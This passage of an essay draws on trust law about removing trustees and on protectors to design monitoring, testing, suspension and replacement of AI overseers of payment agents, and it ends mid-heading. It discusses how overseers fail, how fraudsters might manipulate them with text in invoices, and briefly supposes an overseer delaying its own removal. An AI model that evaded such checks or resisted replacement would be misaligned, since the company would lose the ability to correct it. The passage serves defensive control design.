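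Limited operation is a compromise between fail-open and fail-closed, in which reversible actions proceed and irreversible ones wait. Suppose the payment company's overseer crashes and the engineer on call needs 30 minutes to install another. At 10,000 actions a day, about 208 arrive in that time, of which about 10 are irreversible. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, an average gap contains 0.21 harmful actions, or about one every five gaps. If harm is equally common among irreversible actions, an average gap contains 0.01 actions that are both harmful and irreversible, or about one every 96 gaps.

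An action that has to wait does so for 15 minutes on average if actions arrive evenly.

| Rule | Actions that proceed unreviewed | Harmful actions expected | Harmful and irreversible | Actions that wait | Total waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | 208 | 0.21 | 0.01 | None | None |
| Limited operation | 198 | 0.20 | None | 10 | 2.6 hours |
| Fail-closed | None | None | None | 208 | 52 hours |

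The 52 hours don't include waiting time while the new overseer clears the backlog. If the new overseer can review actions twice as fast as they arrive, it needs another 30 minutes to clear the queue, and actions that arrive during that time also have to wait. This doubles the total waiting time to 104 hours. Under limited operation, the queue of 10 would take less than two minutes to clear.

Fail-open leads to only one irreversible mistake in 96 gaps here. But if fraudsters are behind all the harmful actions and choose only irreversible ones, a company with one such gap a week would suffer about 11 irreversible mistakes a year under fail-open and none under limited operation. The number could be higher still if the fraudsters caused the crash, because the harmful actions would then arrive during the gap instead of evenly through the day.

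Whether an action should wait depends on what the delay costs. If *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, and *d* the cost of the delay, waiting is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *d*

The payments that Coupa's agent prepared averaged about $8,400. If the company would lose the entire amount of a harmful payment, waiting is worthwhile when the delay costs less than 0.001 × $8,400 = $8.40. Delaying a payment by 15 minutes rarely costs that much, though it would if the company missed a payroll deadline. For a reversible action that takes $100 of staff time to undo, the limit is 10 cents. This difference is the argument for limited operation, which depends on the company being able to tell which actions are reversible.

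### What to hold back

Some reversible actions set up irreversible ones. The company's agents also update suppliers' bank details, which an engineer can change back in a minute. But suppose a fraudster gets an agent to change a supplier's account during the gap. The new overseer then sees a payment of the right amount going to the account on file and approves it. Limited operation therefore has to hold back changes to bank details too, or at least block payments to a changed account until the new overseer has reviewed the change.

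Reversible actions can also become irreversible over time. A company may be able to recall a bank transfer at 11 in the evening but not the next morning. In an eight-hour gap, about 3,170 reversible actions would proceed unreviewed, and about three of them would be harmful. If the company can recall payments for only two hours, it should hold back new ones once the gap has lasted nearly that long. The new overseer should start with the unreviewed actions closest to their reversal deadline before it turns to new ones.

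The probable exception in *Barclay* was for urgent steps, reversible or not. Urgency is a poor test for payment agents, but the company can list reversible types of action in advance and build the list into the payment system. A few payments will be both urgent and irreversible, such as a payroll file due at nine. With only about 10 irreversible actions in a 30-minute gap, the engineer could properly check one or two such payments.

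### A simple overseer in reserve

Control engineers have an established method for replacing complex control software while the machine it controls keeps running. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this method, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s, partly to allow such upgrades. It has a complex controller that performs well but may contain faults, and a simple, verified one that performs less well. A decision module monitors the machine and selects which controller runs it.

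This is safe because the switch happens early enough. Engineers first work out the set of conditions from which the simple controller can always bring the machine back to safety. For an aircraft, these would be combinations of speed, angle and other variables. The complex controller can issue any command while the machine is inside this set, but the decision module has to switch to the simple controller before the machine leaves it. Engineers therefore don't need to prove that the complex controller works. The Boeing 777 uses a similar idea, with a backup controller based on the older, well-understood control rules of the 747.

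For the payment company, the complex controller corresponds to the AI overseer and the simple one to a short list of fixed rules. The rules might allow an irreversible payment only if the supplier has been paid before, the bank details have not changed for 90 days, and the amount matches an invoice. If eight of the ten irreversible payments in the gap meet these conditions, only two have to wait. Fixed rules are also hard to manipulate, because any persuasive text a fraudster might put in an invoice has no effect on them.

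The comparison is weaker for verification. Engineers can prove that the rules never allow a payment to a new account, but not that every payment the rules allow is honest. The company also has no measurement like speed or angle to show that it is approaching danger. A decision module can detect that the overseer has stopped answering, but an overseer that approves everything will look normal until money is missing. The company could test for this by regularly submitting fake harmful payments that the overseer ought to block.

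It can, however, set a limit on losses and enforce it exactly. Suppose the company can afford to lose $50,000. The payment system could add up the irreversible payments made during the gap and stop before the total passes that amount. Even if every payment were fraudulent, the company would survive, which is about as close as a payment system can come to the safe conditions in Simplex.

### The stop button in European law

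European law puts more emphasis on being able to stop an AI system than on keeping it running. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can supervise them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to override or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar control that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

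No company has to comply with this article yet. The amending regulation of July 2026 (on EUR-Lex) sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include certain uses in education and the administration of justice. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Agents that pay invoices would probably not count as high-risk. An AI overseer could not satisfy the article by itself, because the article requires human supervision.

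Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that a stop button may not work well for agents. Someone has to specify in advance which events should trigger it, and an agent in an unfamiliar situation may do harm that nobody anticipated. Rolling the system back requires a safe earlier state, and there may be none after an irreversible action. They call it naive to assume, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act does, that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and feasibly halt or reverse its actions. They also point out that the Act requires providers to specify oversight measures but does not clearly oblige the companies that use the system to carry them out.

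The objection about triggers applies fully when the overseer is present but approving the wrong things, but it is weaker when the overseer is absent, because a trigger like "no answer for ten seconds" is easy to specify in advance. The objection about rollbacks is a reason for limited operation, which holds back irreversible actions instead of trying to undo them.

Even a fail-closed rule must define a safe halt. Before stopping, the agents should finish and record any payment they have already begun, so that no payment is sent twice.

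## Incapacity and misconduct: deciding that an overseer must go

An overseer that has crashed obviously needs replacing, but one that still answers every request badly stays in place until someone decides to remove it. Trust law has two main grounds for removing a trustee. Incapacity means that the trustee can no longer do the job, and misconduct means that they have abused or neglected it. A doctor can examine a trustee for incapacity without accusing them of anything, while an allegation of misconduct often ends up in court.

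### Waiting for a court

Suppose the brother who manages the flats develops dementia, forgets to collect the rent and signs whatever a builder puts in front of him. Under the Uniform Trust Code's default rule, he remains trustee until a court either appoints a guardian or conservator to look after his affairs or removes him as unfit.

The Code probably requires a court ruling because incapacity comes in degrees and people disagree about it. California's Probate Code, for example, presumes that everyone can make their own decisions. A diagnosis alone does not rebut that presumption; there must be evidence of a particular deficit, such as poor short-term memory, that affects the kind of decision in question. A court order settles the matter on a known date, and a bank can check it. If no order were required, a relative could declare the brother incapable whenever he refused to sell a flat.

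But a court takes time, and the brother can keep signing contracts until it acts. Guardianship is also expensive and public. Sitkoff (2015), in *Revocable Trusts and Incapacity Planning*, says lawyers for older people increasingly use trusts to avoid guardianship.

### Doctors' letters

A settlor can replace the default with a private procedure. National Law Review's *Estate Planning* suggests relying on a disability panel, the trustee's own doctor or two doctors. Some deeds leave the decision to the other trustees or the family and require no medical evidence, according to Holland & Knight (2014). Many lawyers advise against requiring a doctor's certificate because it can be hard to get. American privacy law requires the trustee's consent to the release of medical information, and deeds often lack it.

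A company that rents its AI overseer can face the same obstacle. If the contract does not let the company test the overseer and read the log, it may be unable to show that anything is wrong. It should secure both rights before it installs the overseer, while the provider still wants the sale.

Incapacity may also be temporary. Heritage Law describes clauses under which a successor acts while the trustee is ill and steps back when the trustee recovers. An overseer that comes back after a crash could likewise resume its role, but it should have to pass a test first, since the fault that caused the crash may still be there.

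### Sterling v. Sterling

In *Sterling v. Sterling* (2015), the California Court of Appeal dealt with a two-doctor clause in a dispute over $2 billion. Donald and Rochelle Sterling, a married couple, were both settlors and trustees of a family trust that owned the Los Angeles Clippers basketball team and about 150 apartment buildings with some 20,000 tenants. Under the deed, a trustee lost office once two doctors had examined them and certified in writing that they were incapacitated. The doctors had to assess capacity regularly in their practice, and neither could be related to a trustee or beneficiary.

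In April 2014, a recording of Donald Sterling making racist remarks became public. The National Basketball Association banned him for life and planned to auction the team. Sponsors threatened to leave, and the team was likely to lose its coach and several players. With Donald's written approval, Rochelle negotiated a sale to Steven Ballmer for $2 billion, $400 million more than the next offer. Donald congratulated her on the price, then refused to sign the agreement and promised to sue.

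A neurologist had examined Donald on 19 May, ten days before Rochelle signed. He could not spell "world" backwards, and when she asked him to keep subtracting seven from 100, he got no further than 93. She and a geriatric psychiatrist who also examined him both concluded that he could no longer act as trustee, so Rochelle removed him under the clause and claimed the power to sell the team alone. Donald responded by revoking the whole trust.

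Rochelle asked the probate court to confirm the removal and the sale, which it did after an eight-day hearing in July. An appeal could still have held up the sale, but a California statute allows the court to direct a trustee to act despite an appeal to prevent injury or loss, and anything the trustee does under that order stays valid whatever the result. Courts reserve this power for exceptional cases with an imminent risk, and the judges found that this was one. Revoking the trust did not stop the sale either, because a trustee keeps the powers needed to wind up a revoked trust. Ballmer bought the team on 12 August 2014, and the Court of Appeal upheld the order 15 months later.

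The clause did not keep the Sterlings out of court. The ACTEC Foundation's *Practical Considerations in Dealing with Incapacity* makes the general point that private alternatives to guardianship work well only while nobody challenges them. The sale survived because of a rule that the trustee's acts would stand even if the removal turned out to be wrong. The payment company needs the same rule for a replacement overseer. If engineers later find that the old overseer was healthy, the payments its replacement approved in the meantime should remain valid, because suppliers will already have relied on them.

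The clause also came into use very late. The neurologist thought Donald had had Alzheimer's disease for at least three years and more likely five, yet the clause didn't require anyone to check. The removal followed a disagreement about a sale, and Donald alleged a secret plan to get rid of him, but the court found no credible evidence of one. A company that tests its overseer every day will find faults sooner, and a bad result will be harder to dismiss as a pretext. Someone could still trigger the replacement on purpose, which is a separate danger.

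A deed may give the trustee a right to challenge the finding, but this right can be hard to use. Coblentz's *When Capacity Becomes A Catch 22* (2026) describes *Herren v. George S.* (2025), a later California case in which a daughter relied on letters from two medical professionals to take over her father's trust. The deed expressly allowed him to contest the finding, but the trial court, without hearing from him, issued a restraining order against a lawyer who had met him and agreed to argue that he was capable. An AI overseer needs no lawyer, but the company loses something if it dismisses a good overseer, so someone other than the person who raised the alarm should be able to repeat the test.

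### Protecting the people who certify

Under the Uniform Directed Trust Act, a doctor who can decide whether a trustee stays in office has a power over the trust, which makes the doctor a trust director (a protector). Trust directors normally have the same fiduciary duties as trustees, and few family doctors would sign a certificate of incapacity on those terms. Section 8(b) therefore exempts health professionals from duty and liability under the Act when they act in their professional capacity, unless the deed provides otherwise.

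The exemption is narrow. *Making Directed Trusts Work* (Morley and Sitkoff, 2018) explains that the doctor remains subject to medical ethics and other professional rules. A trustee who acts on the doctor's direction must still avoid wilful misconduct. If Rochelle Sterling had known that a certificate was false, the exemption would have protected the doctor from liability under the Act but would not have protected her.

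The payment company could make a similar arrangement with an outside firm that tests its overseer. The firm would be responsible for testing competently, but not for every bad payment the overseer approved after passing. Otherwise the firm might refuse the work, or fail every overseer to protect itself. An engineer who knew a test was faulty could not use its result as an excuse.

### Grounds for removal

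Section 706 of the Uniform Trust Code lists the grounds on which a court may remove a trustee. The settlor, a co-trustee or a beneficiary can ask for removal, or the court can act on its own initiative.

| Ground under Section 706 | Counterpart for an AI overseer | Must a suitable successor be available? |
|---|---|---|
| A serious breach of trust | It approves plainly fraudulent payments or stops keeping its log | No |
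| Co-trustees cooperate so badly that the trust's administration suffers | A panel deadlocks so often that payments pile up | No |
| Unfitness, unwillingness or persistent failure to run the trust effectively | It misses far more harmful actions than similar overseers do | No |
| A substantial change of circumstances, or a request by all the qualified beneficiaries | The provider changes the underlying model, or everyone affected wants a different overseer | Yes |

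Withholding information from beneficiaries can be a serious breach, even if no money is missing. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws calls such a breach a particularly appropriate reason to remove a trustee, since it may hide worse violations and leaves beneficiaries unable to protect themselves. An overseer that stops recording its decisions should count as misbehaving for the same reasons, even if every decision anyone can check was correct.

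The third ground covers incapacity and failings that are nobody's fault. It includes years of mediocre results compared with similar trusts, but the court must also find that removal best serves the beneficiaries. Before a court removes an unfit trustee, it should consider whether delegating some tasks would solve the problem. If an overseer handles ordinary invoices well but makes mistakes with foreign currencies, the company could send the foreign payments to a person and keep the overseer for the rest.

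Courts are traditionally slower to remove a trustee whom the settlor chose, especially if the settlor knew of the trustee's failings. Similarly, if the company installed an overseer knowing that it missed 5% of harmful actions, a 5% miss rate is no reason to dismiss it, but a rise to 10% might be.

Only the fourth ground requires a suitable co-trustee or successor to be available. The court must also find that removal serves all the beneficiaries and does not conflict with a material purpose of the trust. These extra conditions make sense because the trustee may be doing nothing wrong, so removal is not urgent. Similarly, a company that wants a cheaper AI overseer can wait until the new one has passed its tests. But if the current overseer is approving fraudulent payments, it should lose its powers even if no successor is ready, and the system can run with limited functions until one is.

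A corporate reorganisation at a bank that serves as trustee is not a change of circumstances unless it affects the service to the trust. With software, the service can change while the name stays the same, because the provider may install a new model. The company should treat the new model as a new overseer and repeat the tests.

### Removal without proof of fault

A court can remove a trustee even if the accusations against them are not proved. The Privy Council's *Letterstedt v Broers* (1884) concerned the estate of a brewer at the Cape of Good Hope. He had appointed three executors and provided for two inspectors to examine the accounts twice a year. By 1866 two of the executors had died, leaving a professional company, the Board of Executors, in sole charge. The Board appointed only its own people as inspectors and charged the estate far too much commission. The brewer's daughter accused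 it of fraud but could not prove it.

The Privy Council removed the Board anyway. It said the "main guide" had to be the beneficiaries' welfare. Friction between a trustee and a beneficiary was not enough in itself to justify removal, but here the overcharging had helped to cause it. The judges also gave weight to how far the Board's position had changed from the one the brewer gave it. They made each side pay its own appeal costs, partly because the Board had good reason to defend its reputation.

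English courts still start from this case when they use their inherent power to remove trustees, according to Boodle Hatfield's *Trustees enduring friction and hostility. Should they stay or should they go?* In an Irish decision summarised in vLex's *Arnott v Arnott* (1924), the court likewise held that it should remove a trustee if the beneficiaries' welfare demanded it, even if nobody had alleged or proved dishonesty or incompetence.

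The welfare test for an AI overseer is whether payments would be safer under a different one. Engineers may need weeks to find out whether an attacker, a faulty update or a badly written instruction made the overseer approve bad payments. The company can replace the overseer before the investigation ends, but the engineers still need to finish it because the replacement may have the same fault.

An AI overseer's position can also change, as the Board's did. Suppose the company approved an overseer as one member of a panel of three, and the other two are now gone. Even if the remaining overseer works exactly as before, it has much more power than the company meant to give it.

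### Suspension

A case like the daughter's can take years, and a dishonest trustee could empty the trust in that time. Section 706 therefore lets the court protect the property before making a final decision. The court can forbid the trustee from taking certain actions, suspend the trustee, or appoint a special fiduciary to do some or all of the trustee's work. Greenleaf Trust's *The Power to Remove a Trustee* (2018) reports that Michigan courts can also order the trustee to produce accounts while the case is pending.

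Suspension is easier to justify than removal because it leaves the question of fault open and the court can lift it. In *Jennings v Murdock* (1976), a Kansas court treated removal as a drastic step to take when the property is actually in danger.

An AI overseer is suspended when the payment system stops accepting its approvals and the standby overseer takes over. The engineers keep the suspended overseer and its log intact. They can send it copies of incoming actions and compare its verdicts with the standby's, without letting its verdicts affect any payment. A milder measure, like an order forbidding certain steps, would remove only its power to approve irreversible payments.

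### Testing an overseer

The nearest thing to a doctor's examination is a known-answer test, in which the company gives the overseer actions whose correct verdicts it already knows. Most published research on testing concerns AI judges, models that grade other models' output. Unlike overseers, judges usually cannot block anything, but both assess work they did not do.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) divides a judge's reliability into four parts: whether its verdicts are valid, whether it resists bias, whether several judges err independently, and whether others can audit the procedure. A judge can do well on one part and badly on another, so a single accuracy score may be misleading.

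The score is especially misleading when harm is rare. An overseer that approves all 10,000 of a day's actions is right about 9,990 of them, which gives it an accuracy of 99.9%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For an overseer that approves everything, observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 0.999, so kappa is zero. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judge models using 541,000 judgments and found that every model's simple agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than its chance-corrected agreement.

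The same research found that a judge can answer very consistently on repeated tests and still be severely biased towards answers in a particular position. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) also reports a study of 102 items in which judges passed every check with cloned answers but failed both strict checks of whether their verdicts were useful. An overseer that approves everything would also be perfectly consistent, so the test needs plenty of harmful actions, with new ones each time.

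Suppose the company slips 25 fake harmful payments into the queue every day and has the payment system discard any that the overseer approves. An alarm goes off if the overseer approves five or more in a day. An overseer that normally misses 5% of harmful payments would set off the alarm on about 0.7% of days. If it deteriorated until it missed 30%, it would set off the alarm on about 91% of days. These rates assume that the fakes are as hard to spot as real fraud and that the overseer cannot tell it is being tested.

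A slow decline is harder to catch. An overseer that now misses 10% would set off the daily alarm only about one day in ten. But over 30 days the company would collect 750 results. A healthy overseer would miss about 38 of them and the declining one about 75, a difference much too large to be chance.

### Comparing the overseer with people

Fake payments show only whether the overseer catches the kinds of fraud the company thought of. To find other errors, people have to check some of its real decisions. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that combined AI evaluations with calibrated human ratings over time, partly to deal with drift.

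If people checked 50 randomly chosen actions a day, they would see a harmful one only about once every 20 days, so they should look mainly at large payments, new suppliers and changed bank details.

*SciIntBench* (2026), which measures whether AI models follow the norms of research integrity, sampled in a similar way. Two AI judges assessed 21,600 responses, and three people checked 1,000 of them, 200 for each of five ways of framing the request. Each pair of people agreed on 90.5% to 93.2% of the responses. An overseer that disagrees with a human reviewer 8% of the time may therefore disagree no more than a second human reviewer would. A rise from 8% to 15% would be more informative.

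Agreement was lowest on covert prompts, both among the people and between the people and the AI judges. Disguised fraud may be equally hard for an overseer to judge, which is a reason to include it in the daily test. Another risk is that an overseer is too lenient and approves too much. According to *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), Thakur and colleagues found in 2025 that only the largest models agreed reasonably well with human graders, and that judges tended to mark generously.

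Loss of service is usually the easiest failure to detect, but it can be partial. In *SciIntBench*, one judge returned a valid judgment on 99.5% of the responses and the other on 95.5%. At the lower rate, the payment company's overseer would fail to give a usable verdict on about 450 actions a day. The company has to decide in advance how many missing verdicts count as incapacity, just as it decides how many seconds the overseer can go without responding before it counts as absent.

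### Why most alarms are false

The daily test described above catches roughly 90% of bad overseers and gives a false alarm on roughly 1% of days. This sounds good enough to justify dismissing any overseer that fails. But suppose that an overseer goes bad on only 1 day in 1,000. Over 1,000 days, the test would catch the one bad day with a probability of 0.9, and it would give about 10 false alarms on the 999 good days. The chance that a given alarm is right is therefore

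(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.083

or about 8%. If the company dismissed its overseer after every alarm, it would lose about 11 good ones for each bad one.

If an overseer takes a second test with fresh fake payments, and that test's errors are independent of the first's, the chance that the overseer is bad rises to 89% when it fails again and falls to about 1% when it passes. This may be a good reason to require two doctors. But a second examination works only if the same problem could not have spoiled both. Donald Sterling's expert argued that stress and distraction had affected his results, although the court found no credible evidence of this. A broken connection to the supplier database could likewise make a good overseer fail twice.

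The company must decide what to do between the first alarm and the second result. Suppose a bad overseer misses 30% of the ten harmful actions a day, and the standby misses 5%. Suspending the bad overseer then prevents 2.5 harmful approvals a day. If each costs $8,400, the average payment that Coupa's agent prepared, keeping the bad overseer costs the company an extra $21,000 a day. Suppose also that a suspension costs $500 in engineers' time, and that choosing, testing and installing a permanent replacement costs $20,000.

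After the first alarm, suspending the overseer for a day costs $500 and saves about $1,700 on average (0.083 × $21,000). Removing it would give the same protection that day but cost $20,000. After a second failure, putting the overseer back would cost about $18,700 a day on average (0.89 × $21,000), so a permanent replacement would pay for itself in just over a day. The company should therefore suspend the overseer automatically at the first alarm and remove it only once a further test, or other evidence, confirms the fault.

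Suspending the overseer helps only if the standby is good. If the standby also missed 30% of harmful actions, the suspension would stop no more fraud when the alarm was right, and would let more through when the alarm was false. The company should test the standby as often as it tests the current overseer.

The 8% also varies. If one provider update in 20 breaks the overseer, an alarm on the day of an update is right about 83% of the time, so the company might skip the second test and return to the previous version at once.

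Removal can also lose useful knowledge, which is harder to put a price on. In the High Court's *Earl Of Yarmouth v Ragley Trust Company Limited & Ors* (2025), a beneficiary wanted to replace two companies that were trustees of land around his family's seat. Their directors objected that an outside firm would know nothing about the trusts. They proposed to retire one at a time over several years, so that each new director could learn from those who remained. An AI overseer may also have learned useful things, such as which suppliers often change their banks. But if it has failed two tests, the company using it should check that knowledge before passing it on to a replacement.

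## The protector: an outside power to remove and appoint

Once an overseer has failed its tests, someone has to dismiss it and choose another. By default, trust law leaves a disputed removal to a court, which would take far too long for a payment system. A settlor can instead give a protector the power to remove and appoint trustees, so the trust can change its trustee in a day. But the protector may choose badly, act out of self-interest or do nothing.

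### Trustees the family did not know

Protectors became common in offshore trusts in the mid to late 1980s. Briggs and Richards explain in their judgment on the X Trusts that a settlor who creates a trust at home can appoint relatives, friends or a family adviser as trustees. Offshore, the trustee is usually a local trust company that hardly knows the family. A protector is often closer to the family and can check what the trust company does.

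In 1989 and 1990, Bermudian companies replaced the English trustees of many of the X Trusts. The beneficiaries lived in England and knew little about the new trustees. The family responded with a plan called "Operation Protector", which introduced standard protector clauses in the mid-1990s (Gloster, 2023, *In the Matter of the X Trusts*). In 55 of the 73 trusts, the trustees themselves added these clauses, giving outsiders the power to dismiss them.

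A company that rents its AI overseer has a similar reason to want a protector. It knows little about how the provider trained the model, and the provider may change it. The company needs someone on its side who understands its payments and can dismiss the overseer without the provider's agreement.

### Removing a trustee without a court

The trust deed in the Missouri case *Robert T. McLean Irrevocable Trust v. Patrick Davis, P.C.* (Burrell, 2009) let the protector remove any trustee and appoint a replacement. If the removed trustee had named a successor, that successor could not take office. The deed required no grounds for removal, and Morley and Sitkoff confirm that the holder of such a power need not show cause unless the deed requires it.

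To use the power, a protector typically signs a document removing the old trustee and appointing the new one, and delivers it to the old trustee. The old trustee should then hand over the property, but if it doubts that the change is valid, it can ask a court first. A court therefore becomes involved only if somebody objects.

The protectors of the X Trusts have a narrower power. They can remove and replace trustees only in an emergency, meaning circumstances that threaten the security of the assets or interfere with running the trust properly. The protectors decide in their "sole and absolute discretion" whether there is an emergency. A trustee resisting removal would presumably have to show that the protectors had acted in bad faith or for an improper purpose, which is much harder than arguing that there was no emergency.

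This wording would suit an engineer on call, who may have good reason to distrust the overseer but no proof, and may hesitate to remove it without clear authority. Software should have less freedom, because a program that could decide for itself what counts as an emergency could remove a good overseer at any time without breaking a rule. The company should instead give the program a list of triggers, such as when the overseer doesn't answer for ten seconds or misses five fake payments in a day, or when a log stops recording.

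### Checking lawfulness or judging merits

Most of the debate about protectors concerns a different power, the power to refuse consent. In 2017 the trustees of the X Trusts proposed to divide the property between two branches of the family, starting from a two-thirds to one-third split. They needed the protectors' consent, and the protectors thought the split unfair. The trustees asked the Bermudian courts whether the protectors could refuse for that reason.

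The branch that stood to receive two-thirds called the protectors watchdogs and argued that they could only check whether the proposal was lawful, meaning one that reasonable, properly informed trustees could make. In its view, the trustees' job was to decide and the beneficiaries were entitled only to lawful decisions, so the protectors had nothing more to protect. It also argued that protectors who owed a duty to all the beneficiaries could not judge a proposal that favoured some of them, and warned of duplicated work and deadlock.

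The other branch pointed to the deed, which required the protectors' consent without limiting their reasons for refusing it. That branch lost before the first judge and in the Court of Appeal, but in March 2026 the Privy Council decided that the protectors could also judge the merits.

Briggs and Richards began with what a consent requirement normally means. If a lease requires the landlord's consent before the tenant keeps a pet, the landlord can refuse for almost any reason unless the lease or a statute says otherwise. They then looked for something in the deed that restricted the protectors more tightly and found nothing. Several clauses pointed the other way:

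- The protectors could waive their right of consent, even permanently, which would be strange if their job was to stop unlawful acts.
- Only major decisions needed their consent, although a settlor would want to prevent unlawful acts of every kind.
- The deed did not require the protectors to be lawyers, and professional trustees could take their own legal advice.

The judges also rejected the argument from the beneficiaries' rights, because the settlor had set up trustees and protectors to work together and the beneficiaries were entitled to the benefit of both. The protectors' duties about favouring some beneficiaries over others had to fit the job they had taken on.

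They accepted that the trustees and the protector might deadlock, but said that both had a duty to seek common ground. The Jersey case of the Piedmont and Riviera trusts, which they discuss at length, shows how this can work. The protector would not accept a plan the trustees had drawn up in November 2019, so the trustees changed it, and the protector agreed to the new version in early 2021. The judge left open whether a court could step in if a deadlock did real damage.

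The ruling is about consent and depends on the wording of these trusts, but it does not decide when a protector may remove a trustee. Briggs and Richards mention the removal power only in passing, as one that plainly involves discretion. Other courts may view consent powers differently, and the law firm Carey Olsen considers the question still unsettled in Guernsey.

The payment company will face the same question if it requires a committee's consent to important changes, such as a higher payment limit or a new version of the overseer. The company should state whether the committee checks only that a change follows company policy or also whether it is a good idea. A human committee can reasonably do either. Leaving the role unstated is riskier if an AI system replaces the committee, because the system may interpret its role differently from one request to the next.

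Under the Jersey judgment, a protector must not force the trustee into a particular decision by refusing consent to every other one, because the protector would then be doing the trustee's job. Similarly, a protector who threatened to remove an AI overseer unless it approved a certain payment would be doing the overseer's job. The company can prevent this by letting the protector suspend, remove and appoint overseers, but not send them instructions.

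### The duties of a protector who can remove trustees

A protector who can remove a trustee without grounds could do so to help a friend or settle a quarrel. Jersey law guards against this by making the power fiduciary. According to a Mondaq account of the Jasmine Trustees case, anyone who uses such a power must act in good faith and in the interests of the beneficiaries as a whole. They must consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, have no ulterior purpose, and reach a decision that a reasonable person in their position could reach.

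The Uniform Directed Trust Act, by contrast, does not apply the duties of trust directors to powers to appoint or remove trustees. Morley and Sitkoff, who led the drafting, explain that lawyers' practice of granting these powers developed separately from directed trusts, and the drafters did not want to disturb it. The solicitor whose only powers are to dismiss the brother and choose his replacement would therefore not count as a trust director or owe a director's duties. This is odd, given that the Act needs a special exemption to free doctors who certify incapacity from those duties.

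State laws vary too. When Morley and Sitkoff wrote in 2018, Delaware presumed that trust advisers, including protectors, were fiduciaries, but let the deed provide otherwise.

Software cannot owe a duty that a court would enforce, so the company has to impose one on the people who hold the removal power, or on those who set up the software that holds it. The Jersey duties would serve well as a checklist. For example, an employee who replaced the overseer because it kept blocking payments to a friend's firm would be acting for an ulterior purpose, even if the new overseer was just as good.

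A 2026 Guernsey case shows how a protector can replace trustees carefully. Bedell Cristin's *Royal Court of Guernsey blesses "onshoring" of trusts for non-financial benefit* (2026) describes the X Trusts, which were worth about £192 million and are unrelated to the Bermudian trusts of the same name. The adult beneficiaries all lived in Britain and wanted the trusts to pay British tax, for moral reasons. The protector decided to replace the Guernsey trustees with a British one, although the trusts might have grown to as much as £82 billion by 2134 offshore. The protector took legal and actuarial advice, looked at alternatives, consulted widely and recorded its reasons. The court approved the decision because a reasonable protector could have made it, whether or not the judge would have.

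That care suits a planned replacement, for instance when the company chooses a slower overseer because its suppliers prefer fewer mistakes to faster payment. But when an overseer is approving fraudulent payments, the protector has to act first and write down the reasons afterwards.

### An unsuitable successor

The Jasmine Trustees case involved the same Piedmont and Riviera trusts, some years earlier. The protector was also a beneficiary, along with his two sons and his daughter. In late 2013 he decided to replace the trustees with a small New Zealand company. The existing trustees doubted that the company was suitable and asked the children for their views. When the children disagreed, the trustees asked the Jersey court whether they should hand over the assets.

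The court found that the father had apparently failed to consider some obvious problems. The new company had been slow to supply routine information about itself. The father knew little about its finances or its directors' experience, and nothing about its insurance. It appeared to belong entirely to one of its directors and to have no internet presence. It was many time zones away from the beneficiaries, most of whom lived in the United States. The court held that no reasonable person would have appointed it on this basis.

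The removal of the old trustees then failed as well, because the court treated removal and appointment as so closely linked that neither could take effect without the other. The old trustees stayed in office, which was sensible because nobody had shown that they were doing a bad job. But if the payment company copied this rule, an overseer that approves fraud could be put back in charge when its replacement failed its tests. The company should therefore record the removal and the appointment as separate decisions. If the replacement proves unsuitable, the standby should continue.

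In Jersey, the outgoing trustees spotted the problem. But an AI overseer that someone wants to replace for misbehaving should not be able to delay its own removal, so the company needs another check on the protector's choice. The company could accept only replacements that a different team has already tested. The protector would then choose from perhaps three overseers, and even a careless choice would do limited harm.

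The father retired soon after the case began, and his sons became protectors. They were fighting their sister in an American lawsuit that included allegations of fraud and dishonesty against them. She objected, and the court held that no reasonable person would have appointed them either, because she could not expect them to treat her fairly.

Even so, the father recovered his legal costs from the trusts, because the court did not want to punish someone who had used a fiduciary power honestly but badly. The company should treat its engineers the same way. If an engineer removes a healthy overseer in good faith, the company loses the $20,000 assumed earlier for a permanent replacement. If it disciplines the engineer, the next engineer may leave a bad overseer in place until morning.

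### Protectors with money at stake

The Billevese Trust in Guernsey had two classes of protector with the same powers and equal votes. Its sole beneficiary, Cynthia Bernheim, could remove the Class B protectors but not the Class A protectors, who were former business associates of her grandfather. *Trusts* (2026), by Collas Crill, the law firm that acted for her, puts the trust's assets at about $325 million.

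After her grandmother died, the trustee proposed a restructuring that would cut costs and replace the investment managers. One of the Class A protectors had a financial interest in those managers. The Class A protectors refused to attend a meeting about the proposal unless the trustee guaranteed that the managers would keep some of the assets. The Class B protectors supported the change, but the protectors had to decide unanimously, and relations between the two classes had broken down, according to Mills & Reeve's *Protector, interrupted* (2026).

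Bernheim had to go to court to have the Class A protectors removed, and the court removed them in August 2025. It applied the welfare test from *Letterstedt v Broers*, the case about the brewer's estate. Walkers' *Removal of a protector* (2025) stresses that the court did not need to find misconduct, though the court was highly critical of the protectors' behaviour. The protectors had offered to resign months before the trial, but only if they could choose their replacement. After the judgment, they agreed to pay Bernheim's costs themselves.

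A protector of an AI overseer could have the same conflict. Suppose the company asks a consultancy to decide when to replace its overseer. If the consultancy earns a commission from the overseer's provider, it will be tempted to explain away bad test results. If it earns one from a competing provider, it may be too quick to find fault. The company should ask about such payments before it appoints a protector, and again every year.

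The committee need not exclude everyone with an interest. In the Guernsey tax case, family members sat on the protector's board although they were also beneficiaries. The court accepted this because the protector had disclosed the conflict, involved independent directors and taken legal advice. The company's head of payments may want a lenient overseer that lets more payments through, but also knows a great deal about how the overseer behaves, and could give evidence to the committee without having a vote.

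### A protector who did nothing

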